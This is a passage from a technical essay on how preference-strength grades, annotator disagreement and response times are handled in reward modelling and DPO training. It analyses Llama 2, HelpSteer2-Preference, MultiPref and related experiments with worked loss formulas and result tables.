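In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. The safety model's accuracy was 94.3% when only the preferred response was safe, 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. The last two groups made up 82% of the safety data. The 94.3% may overstate the model's accuracy, because Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

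Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" grades fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's progress, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. But Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens. These changes could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, Meta spent a growing share of its labelling budget on close pairs.

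### Forcing a choice

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators independently compare each pair of responses in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data. The scale had six options, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Annotators could also answer that neither response was valid if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The team offered no "tie" or "unsure" option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences.

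One result supports this choice. The annotators had also scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and on 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, they still consistently preferred one response. Equal scores may therefore only mean that the scale is too coarse. However, consistency alone does not show that the preferred response was better, since annotators could all like something superficial, such as length.

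A forced choice may also record small biases as preferences. Annotators slightly preferred the second response on 18.5% of pairs and the first on 14.8%. Among stronger preferences the figures were closer, at 23.1% and 21.7%. This would happen if people tended to favour the response they read last, because a weak tendency can tip only close decisions. But Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

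AI judges can be very sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three open-weight models judge pairs from MultiPref, a public preference dataset, in both orders. Depending on the model, swapping the responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs.

The HelpSteer2 annotators often disagreed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels.

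They then filtered the data by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to a whole number. The result was zero for 22% of the remaining pairs, which they also dropped because such labels might add noise. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878.

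Much of this rise is automatic, because discarding the labels that differ most raises agreement in any dataset. The team also lost the pairs whose labels rounded to zero. Three labels can pass the two-point test and still round to zero only if all three are slight preferences split two to one, as in −1, −1 and 1. A majority vote would have kept these pairs. Except for a few pairs with fewer than three usable labels, each pair that survived has three labels in the same direction.

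But three people can agree on a close pair by chance. Suppose three people compare A with B, the two similar answers about painkillers, and each has a 55% chance of preferring A. They will all agree about a quarter of the time, and in more than a third of those cases they will agree on B. The filter can also remove pairs with a real difference. At a gap of 1, where the better response wins 73% of the time, three people will split 59% of the time.

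Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure for a later and larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, with a kappa of 0.890 after filtering. They released the pairs whose scores average zero but did not train their reward models on them.

### How annotators use the scale

The meaning of a grade can vary from one part of a dataset to another. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the grades for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster near −2 and 2, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around zero. Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three groups, and a company called Translated managed the multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection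 of conversations with ChatGPT.

Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also managed the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose grades cluster around zero, and the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too. So a "better" in one part of the data may mean the same as a "slightly better" in another, and nobody has established why. Developers who turn grades into numbers for training have to assume that a grade means the same thing throughout.

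Individual annotators also differ in how they use ties and rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of images. When they compared two images, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across experts. When they scored single images from 1 to 5, the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which fits the worry that some annotators use ties to avoid choosing.

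In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found that ties on the Chatbot Arena website were concentrated among comparisons of closely matched language models. Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive vote as proof that two models are equally good, because confirming a small lead can take hundreds of votes.

### Disagreement and indifference

An average rating near zero can mean that annotators have no preference or that they have opposite ones. Four annotators' ratings would average zero if all four called answer A and its reworded copy a tie. They would also average zero if, for a riskier medical question, two strongly preferred an answer and the other two strongly preferred a refusal.

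Soft labels, which replace a plain win or loss with a probability, can hide the same difference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calculates them from the annotators' votes and counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so both pairs would get a soft label of 0.5. Three votes for A and one for B give 0.75, as do two votes for A and two ties.

To separate the two cases, researchers need each annotator's label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained these for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of about 10,000 pairs, and they could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. For HelpSteer2, the team inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their helpfulness scores for the two responses. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured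 different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

The team then examined samples of diverging pairs for likely causes, and a pair could have several. The most common was length or level of detail, which they found in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common. Errors in a response appeared in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

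Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste, not careless labelling. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately with one another, and two responses may differ in length without that difference having caused the disagreement.

Ordinary reward models do not seem to detect these splits. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average helpfulness scores gave the two responses a mean reward gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on which was better and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The mean gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides. A pair can therefore have a reward gap of ordinary size even when annotators disagree about it.

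The team also tested whether a small reward-model gap could identify the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind above a randomly chosen pair without such a split. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard models. A classifier that predicts the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but both models would still miss many divided pairs.

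AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed, 42.6% of shared ties and 73.8% of diverging pairs. A developer who uses an AI judge's ties to identify close pairs will find some of the pairs to which people are indifferent, but will miss most of the pairs on which people disagree.

MultiPref collected labels from both experts and crowdworkers, so their preferences can be compared. Jha found that the two experts who labelled a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

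Chance alone could produce reversals at about this rate. If there are no ties and all four annotators independently pick the better response 82% of the time, experts and crowdworkers with the same tastes will still name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group is unanimous.

Jha also found that the two groups' majority labels differed about as often for closely matched language models (48%) as for widely separated ones (51%). This doesn't necessarily contradict Touvron and colleagues, who saw more agreement when the two responses were more distinct. Jha measured the gap between the models' overall quality, and a strong model and a weak one can still write equally good answers to an easy prompt.

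Asking people to judge the same pairs again can separate a person's own inconsistency from differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, generated with and without personal information. Ten returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier judgments. They preferred the same response in 17 of the 29 pairs they had first graded "slightly better" (58.6%) and in 34 of the 46 they had graded "much better" (73.9%). The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs for their reward model.

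The sample is too small to confirm that the two grades differ in consistency, since the standard error of the 15-point difference is about 11 points. A move to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Even so, people changed their answers on about a quarter of the pairs where they had stated a strong preference. Two people with identical tastes would probably disagree often too, so some of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may come from inconsistent annotators.

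Most datasets cannot be used to measure how much groups of annotators differ. Jha examined four and found that two did not allow the comparison. One had a single participant per conversation, and the other, the standard release of HelpSteer2, contains only aggregated scores.

### Response time

If only one person labels each pair, disagreement can't be measured. The time that person takes might substitute for it, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better, as they did in the bar-judging experiment that Xing reanalysed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) argues that using response times can speed up learning from choices, especially when preferences are strong.

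Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain the link with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person adds up evidence over time. The total drifts towards the better option but also fluctuates at random, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold at $+a$ or $-a$. A wide gap produces a fast drift and a quick decision. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $u$ is the Bradley–Terry gap, the average decision time is

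$$\mathbb{E}[T] = a^2\,\frac{\tanh(u/2)}{u/2}$$

which approaches $a^2$ as the gap shrinks to zero. Compared with a tie, a decision takes 99.7% as long at a gap of 0.2, 69% at 2.4, 39% at 5 and 20% at 10.

Response times should therefore be most useful for distinguishing between large gaps. The better response wins nearly every time at gaps of both 5 and 10, so the labels look almost the same, but decisions at a gap of 10 take about half as long as those at a gap of 5. Response times are little help in distinguishing a tie from a gap of 0.2.

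Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error from using labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times reduces this to polynomial growth. They tested their method on a public collection of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model predicts, which the test did not check.

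Evidence from real language tasks is scarce. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times, and argues that they should. MultiPref is an exception, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used its response times in *ResponseRank* to train reward models to give wider score gaps to pairs that an annotator had judged more quickly. To allow for slow readers and long texts, they compared times only between judgments by the same annotator on texts of similar length.

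The times were still a poor guide to strength. Using agreement among the four annotators instead raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the standard loss. Using annotators' own strength grades raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement was the best signal of the three, but it requires several labels per pair.

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation times failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to grade, categorise and justify their choices, which takes time unrelated to the gap between the responses. Reading adds time too, but the drift-diffusion formula covers only the decision, and two long responses may take much longer to read than to choose between.

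How annotators read may be more revealing than how long they take. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examined reading behaviour during preference labelling and found that annotators who agreed with others were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have switched between the two responses at least twice. Both habits lengthen response time, so a slow label may come from a careful reader or an undecided one.

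## Experiments that put strength grades into the loss

When developers discard strength grades before training, a pair graded "significantly better" affects the model the same way as one graded "slightly better". Some teams have added the grades to the loss, first for reward models and later for DPO, with conflicting results. A grade can enter the loss in different places, and a loss that improves how a model ranks responses does not always improve the responses it writes.

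### Three ways to use a grade

Suppose a developer turns each grade into a number $m$, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". Let $u$ be the gap that the model currently gives to the pair. The developer can subtract $m$ from the gap inside the logistic function, which makes it a margin term, or can leave the gap alone and multiply the pair's whole loss by $m$. The grade can also become a soft label $q$, the share of annotators the developer expects to agree with the preference. The losses are

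$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(u-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(u), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The table shows how hard each loss pushes the two rewards apart in one step of gradient descent. A negative number means the loss pulls them together.

| Loss | Current gap −3 | Current gap 1 | Current gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
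| Plain | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin term of 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Margin term of 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Multiplier of 3 | 2.86 | 3 × 0.27 = 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

A margin term of 3 and a multiplier of 3 have similar effects at a gap of 1, but they differ a lot at other gaps. A margin term cannot raise the push above 1, so it makes almost no difference to a pair the model ranks badly wrong, whereas the multiplier triples the push. The margin term keeps pushing when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap, while the multiplier has little effect there.

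For a single pair, a margin term is itself a kind of multiplier, one that changes as the gap does. It multiplies the plain weight by

$$\frac{1+e^{u}}{1+e^{u-m}}$$

For $m=3$, this factor is close to 1 when the order is badly wrong, 1.9 at a gap of zero, 3.3 at a gap of 1 and about 20 at very wide gaps.

A soft label $q$ instead sets a target for the gap $u$. The push on the gap is $q-\sigma(u)$, which reaches zero when $u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q=0.9$, the target is a gap of 2.2, and the loss shrinks any gap larger than that. For $q=0.6$, the target is only 0.4, so the loss would shrink a gap of 1. When each pair has only one label, margin terms and multipliers set no such limit on the gap.

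Multipliers and margin terms also differ in how they treat split votes. Under the plain loss, the 55–45 split between A and B, the two similar answers about painkillers, gives a reward gap of 0.2. If all the annotators choose the same grade, a multiplier strengthens both sides equally and the gap stays at 0.2. A margin term of 1 raises it to 0.37, and a margin term of 3 raises it to 1.6, which is the gap the plain loss would give if A won 83% of comparisons. Rewards trained with a margin term therefore do not translate directly into win probabilities.

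Suppose the annotators split evenly between A and B, but A's supporters call it "much better" and B's supporters call it "slightly better". The plain loss gives a gap of zero. With $m = 3$ for "much better" and $m = 1$ for "slightly better", the margin loss gives a gap of 1 in A's favor and the scaled loss gives 1.1. Both graded losses favor A because its supporters' preferences are stronger.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

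Touvron and colleagues added a margin term to the reward-model loss for Llama 2 and tested two sets of values on the helpfulness data. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, for the four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The table gives each model's accuracy on test pairs.

| Margins in training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
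|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, and large margins slightly lowered it on the closest ones. All the effects are small, and Touvron and colleagues give no error bars. The standard error of one model's overall accuracy would be 0.4 points even if the test set contained all 14,000 pairs that Meta held out. The differences between models are probably more precise, since all three models ranked the same pairs.

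The closest pairs have a margin of zero in both sets, so their loss is the same as without margins. Any change in accuracy on these pairs must come from the other pairs' greater influence. At a gap of zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5 under the plain loss. Large margins raise the weight of a "significantly better" pair to 0.95, nearly twice that of one of the closest pairs, while small margins raise it only to 0.73.

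The margin term also moved scores on the test set towards the extremes, where they formed two clusters, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can be sensitive to a shift like this, and they suggest more work on calibrating rewards. The concern is reasonable because the language model learns from differences in score. If most acceptable responses have similar scores in the upper cluster, the model gains a lot of reward by leaving the lower cluster but little by improving further, and accuracy on pairs would not reveal this problem.

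Meta dropped the margin term for its next generation of models, Llama 3 (2024). It reported, without giving figures, that the benefit had diminished as the data grew. Annotators still graded their preferences on four levels, but for both reward modeling and DPO, Meta kept only pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with more similar responses.

The filter may be part of the reason the margin term stopped helping. Llama 2's large margins would give the two remaining grades values of 2 and 3, which are too close to separate the pairs much. The filter also gives close pairs a weight of zero, while the margin term had only lowered their weight relative to other pairs.

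Meta did keep one source of subtle comparisons. Annotators edited some of the preferred responses, which produced rankings with the edited response first, the original second and the rejected one third. An edited response may be only a little better than the original, but the direction of that preference is probably more reliable than a vote between two near-equal responses, because the annotator was trying to improve the original.

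### Margins and multipliers on the same data

Llama 2's test compared margin terms only with the plain loss. Wang and colleagues introduced the "Scaled Bradley-Terry" loss, which uses the multiplier $m$, and compared it with the plain and margin losses on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. They set $m$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They describe the multiplier as equivalent to showing the model the stronger preferences more often.

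In one round, each reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In another round, each started from a regression model the team had trained to predict the helpfulness score of a single response. The table gives overall scores on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 comparisons covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

| Loss | Started from Llama 3.1 | Started from the regression model |
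|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The multiplier came first in both rounds. The regression model scored 93.0 before this extra training, so the plain loss made it slightly worse, the margin term left it unchanged, and only the multiplier improved it. Although the plain loss and the margin term tied at 91.5, the margin term scored much higher on safety (94.6 against 90.5) and lower on reasoning (94.8 against 97.9).

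Wang and colleagues chose from the same learning rates for every loss, so the comparison is fairly even. But for each loss they reported the checkpoint that scored best on RewardBench out of several, so all the figures are probably a little too high and small differences may be luck. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, its score fell to 93.3. The multiplier's 0.7-point lead over the margin term in the same column is not much larger than this 0.4-point drop, whether the drop came from removing the overlap or from ordinary variation between runs.

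Wang and colleagues explain the multiplier's success by working out the losses for typical cases. When annotators call a response "much better" and the model ranks it first by a gap of only 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that the high margin loss could lead the model away from a correct ranking. When the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order by a gap of 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15, so the multiplier penalises serious mistakes more than the margin does.

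The gradients support only part of this explanation. On the badly misranked pair, the multiplier's gradient is 2.9 times as large as the margin term's, a bigger difference than between the losses. On the correctly ranked pair, the two gradients are about equal, at 0.81 and 0.88, and both widen the gap in the right direction. A high loss on that pair cannot directly reverse its order, though it can reduce the influence of other pairs on training. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multiplier is less affected by annotators' errors, since these are more common among slight preferences, which get the least weight.

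The experiment tested only one scale of margins, and a smaller one might have done better. Even a "slightly better" pair had a margin term of 1, the value used only for the clearest pairs in Llama 2's small-margin setting. Scale matters much less for multipliers, because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels any factor common to all the losses. Changing the numbers from 1, 2 and 3 to 10, 20 and 30 would therefore barely change a model trained with multipliers, but it would greatly change one trained with margins.

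The multiplier's lead largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same pairs and losses for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model, the length-adjusted win rate was 40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% for the margin term and 41.0% for the multiplier, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, all three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model reached 57.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.0% on Arena-Hard, so the training method mattered far more than using grades.

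The value of $\beta$ helps explain why the margin term made so little difference in DPO. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for this version, so the log-odds between two responses would have to move 3,000 from their value under the reference model to reach an implicit gap of 3. Responses of a few hundred tokens almost certainly can't produce a shift that large. If the implicit gap stays near zero, the weights stay near 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades, and the margin term acts as a mild multiplier throughout training.

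### Offsets and targets in DPO

An earlier paper, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already adapted DPO to use the size of a preference. It subtracts an offset from the implicit reward gap, just as Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin term from the reward gap. The paper derives this from a random model of choice in which each implicit reward receives independent Gumbel noise. Under this model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the preferred response still has the higher reward after noise is added. The version with an offset gives the probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than the offset.

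In the main experiments, the offset was the logarithm of $d$, the difference between the two responses' scores. The logarithm is negative when $d$ is below 1, so the offset then loosens the loss. At an implicit gap of zero, the weight is

$$\sigma(\log d) = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

which is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.1 and 0.5 for a difference of 1. In a test on film reviews, the scores ran from 0 to 2 and the largest possible difference gave a weight of only 0.67. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, so they never had a weight above 0.33 at the start. This method therefore changes training mainly by playing down close pairs.

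In the film-review test, the team steered GPT-2 models towards positive sentiment, using many values of $\beta$. They looked for the models with the best trade-offs, meaning that no other model had both a higher reward and less drift from the reference model. The offset method produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs.

Another experiment trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to be less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were closer. Grades may matter more when data are scarce, which fits Meta's experience with Llama 3.

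The conditions of both tests favoured grades, because classifiers supplied the scores and the evaluation rewarded the same property that the classifiers measured. The offsets were therefore precise measurements of the goal, unlike a person's choice between "better" and "slightly better".

Offsets based on human scores gave less convincing results. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the team computed the offsets from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures. It chose the offset version 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

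The choice of offset also affected how far the models drifted from the reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the film-review test, models with logarithmic offsets reached a reward of about 0.8 at a drift of 0.4. Models that used the raw score difference reached the same reward at a drift of about 1. Larger offsets could raise the reward further, but with more drift.

Margin matching uses the grade as a target for the implicit reward gap. A developer can convert a rated gap into a soft label or penalise the squared distance between the implicit gap and a chosen value. In 2024, some researchers applied the same principle when they proposed training an implicit reward to match an explicit reward model. These losses all narrow a gap that has grown too wide, which an offset cannot do.

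Margin matching has the weakness of needing a well-calibrated scale. Suppose 73% of people would agree with a typical "slightly better" label, so the target gap should be 1. If the developer assumes 60%, the loss will pull these pairs back to a gap of 0.4, which is too small. By contrast, an offset still pushes every pair in the direction of its label even when the offset is the wrong size.

### Asking which preference is stronger

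Annotators may agree about which response is better and still grade the strength of that preference differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* replaces grades with comparisons between preferences. For example, an annotator who prefers A to both B and C might say that the preference over C is stronger, without putting a number on either.

The method uses the gap of the weaker pair as a margin term for the stronger one:

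$$-\log\sigma\big(u_{\text{strong}} - \bar u_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

Here $u_{\text{strong}}$ is the implicit gap of the stronger pair. The margin $\bar u_{\text{weak}}$ is the implicit gap of the weaker pair, clipped to between zero and a chosen maximum. The team treats this margin as a constant during training, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker pair's gap. They compute the margin with a slowly updated copy of the model to keep it from changing too quickly.

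Each comparison trains the model only on the stronger pair, so the choice of comparisons also determines how often the model trains on each pair. The team tried balanced sampling, which the paper calls iterative, and random sampling. Balanced sampling compares each pair with two weaker ones, so the model trains on all pairs equally often. Random sampling draws any two pairs, so the model trains on a pair stronger than 90% of the data about nine times as often as on one stronger than 10%, and hardly ever on the closest pairs. Random sampling therefore uses something like a multiplier as well as an inferred margin.

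In the main experiment, the team trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback, which has AI-written scores that give a rated gap for every pair. The team used these gaps to decide which preference was stronger, but did not use the scores themselves in the new method. It also trained DPO variants that used the rated gaps directly, and ran each variant six times. A larger reward model judged the responses against those of plain DPO.

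| DPO variant | Accuracy on test pairs | Correlation with rated gaps | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin term of 1 for all pairs | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| Rated gap as margin term | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Rated gap as multiplier | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Inferred margin, balanced sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% |
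| Inferred margin, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% |

The variant with balanced sampling was by far the most accurate on test pairs but wrote worse responses than the variant with random sampling. It classified more close pairs correctly but got more clear-cut pairs wrong. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, while a language model that gets a clear-cut pair wrong may learn to write much worse responses. The paper suggests that balanced sampling overfitted to noisy close pairs. It also derives a bound on error in which each pair contributes one over its squared margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 times as much as a pair with a margin of 1.

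The margin term did better than the multiplier in this experiment, the reverse of their order in Wang and colleagues' test. The two had similar accuracy, but the margin term won 61.3% of comparisons with plain DPO and the multiplier won 53.7%. On AlpacaEval 2 the margin term scored 12.4% and the multiplier 11.0%, with uncertainties of about 0.7 points each. The two experiments do not necessarily contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues' clearest result for the multiplier concerned how well reward models rank responses.

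The judge in the win-rate test may also have favoured margins. It was the UltraFeedback team's reward model, trained on the same AI scores with the same kind of margin term. It agreed with GPT-4.1 mini, another AI judge, on 69% of a sample of prompts. AlpacaEval 2, which used a different judge, also ranked the inferred margin with random sampling first, at 14.2%, but with smaller differences.

To imitate real annotation, the team then took 5,000 pairs and asked GPT-4.1 mini which of two preferences was stronger. With random sampling, the inferred margin won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, the rated margin won 56.9%, and the multiplier won 50.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, the inferred and rated margins scored nearly the same, at 11.1% and 10.4%. The multiplier was the most accurate on test pairs this time, at 64.0%, while the rated margin (61.3%) fell below plain DPO (62.8%).

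The team used about two of these comparisons for each original pair, and each one requires an annotator to consider two prompts and four responses. With human annotators, the same money might buy many more ordinary preference pairs.

### Margins without grades

Other methods set margins without judgments of strength. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate a margin for each pair from the language model's implicit gap and update it during training. Pairs with a wider gap get a larger margin, and a penalty keeps the margins near a common value.

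The reasoning is that a small implicit gap indicates an ambiguous pair whose label may be wrong. That is doubtful early in training, when the model may not have learned the difference yet. For each training pair, Sun and colleagues generated five responses to a prompt and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The reward-model gap in such pairs tends to be large, even when the language model's implicit gap is small. Huang and colleagues' analysis suggests that pairs with this combination are among the most useful, but this method would reduce their margins.

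Sun and colleagues also argue that their method amounts to adaptive label smoothing, with softer labels for more ambiguous pairs. They prove an approximate equivalence, but only between the values of the two losses, not their gradients. At a gap of 1, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss from 0.31 to 0.47, and so does softening the label from 1 to 0.84. But the higher margin increases the size of the gradient from 0.27 to 0.38, while the softer label reduces it to 0.11. Their formula also gives a negative amount of smoothing if the method lowers the margin of a correctly ranked pair.

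The benchmark results support the method better than this argument does. Sun and colleagues added their margins to SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and normally uses one constant margin. Across four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, the average of two AlpacaEval 2 scores and one Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 to 5.8 points. Adding the margins to ordinary DPO raised the average by 1.1 to 6.2 points. Training took less than 1% longer.

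They also tested the method on wrong labels by flipping 10% or 20% of the preferences for one model, Mistral. Their version of SimPO had the highest average score at both noise levels. But with 20% of labels flipped, its average fell by 4.3 points, more than the 3.8 for ordinary SimPO and the 3.0 for a version with fixed soft labels.

This is partly because a mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks the other way already has almost the maximum gradient weight. At a gap of −5.5, lowering the margin from 1 to 0 reduces the weight only from 0.998 to 0.996. Dynamic margins therefore offer little protection against the wrong labels that conflict most with the model's ranking.

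Choosing a margin is also difficult because the right size depends on the data and on the units of the gap. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Pythia, with SimPO at three margins. On data with small gaps, the win rate was 49.5% with a margin of 1, 46.9% with a margin of 3 and 3.2% with a margin of 6. On data with large gaps, the win rate changed by little more than one percentage point across the same margins.

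Part of the collapse on close pairs may come from the low $\beta$ used with them, whatever their quality, so the result may be weaker evidence than it looks that large margins ruin training on such pairs. Fan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data. SimPO multiplies the average log-probability per token by $\beta$, so the difference needed to meet a margin is the margin divided by $\beta$. A margin of 6 therefore required a difference of 3 per token on the small-gap data and 0.6 on the large-gap data. A difference of 3 means that the typical token of the preferred response has to be about 20 times as probable as that of the rejected one.

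Their own method removes $\beta$ from the problem by turning the gap into a ratio. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, the ratio is

$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give a ratio of 0.2. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both averages by $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. Before training, the developer measures the ratio for all pairs and sets a common target near the top of the distribution. Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for data with large ones.

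The loss penalises the squared distance to the target. Once a pair has passed the target, the penalty is much weaker, so the loss hardly pulls the pair back. This is a compromise between a margin term and margin matching. It solves the problem of units, but every pair has the same target, so the method does not use differences in preference strength.

### Information or different weights

A model might learn from grades how much better one response is than another, or grades might only make it give more weight to pairs with more reliable labels. The variant of DPO with a margin term of 1 for every pair helps to separate these effects because it changes the loss without using grades. In the main experiment of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, this variant left the correlation with rated gaps at 0.29, while rated margins and multipliers both raised it to 0.34. Models trained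 with the scores predicted the strength of preferences on new pairs somewhat better, which suggests that the scores added information.

The multiplier produced this improvement even though it only reweights pairs and never sets a target for the size of the reward gap. A response that wins strong preferences gets more weight than one that wins weak preferences, and a model that generalises across similar pairs can turn this into a difference in reward that reflects the strength annotators reported.

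With 5,000 pairs, the multiplier raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.15, while the rated margin and the fixed margin both lowered it to 0.10. The multiplier and the rated margin used identical scores, so the rated margin failed because of how the margin loss used those scores on a small dataset.

Results with AI scores may also overstate how much human grades help. UltraFeedback's scores come from AI models that apply one scale to every response, while human annotators differ in how they use a scale. Kaufmann and colleagues found no clear benefit from human grades on MultiPref. Wang and colleagues got a clearer benefit from grades that annotators gave while comparing the two responses. Starting from the same regression model and training with the multiplier, they scored 93.7 on RewardBench with these grades and 92.9 with differences between separate helpfulness scores. But using score differences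 could also change which response won and which pairs counted as ties, so preference strength may not account for the whole gap.

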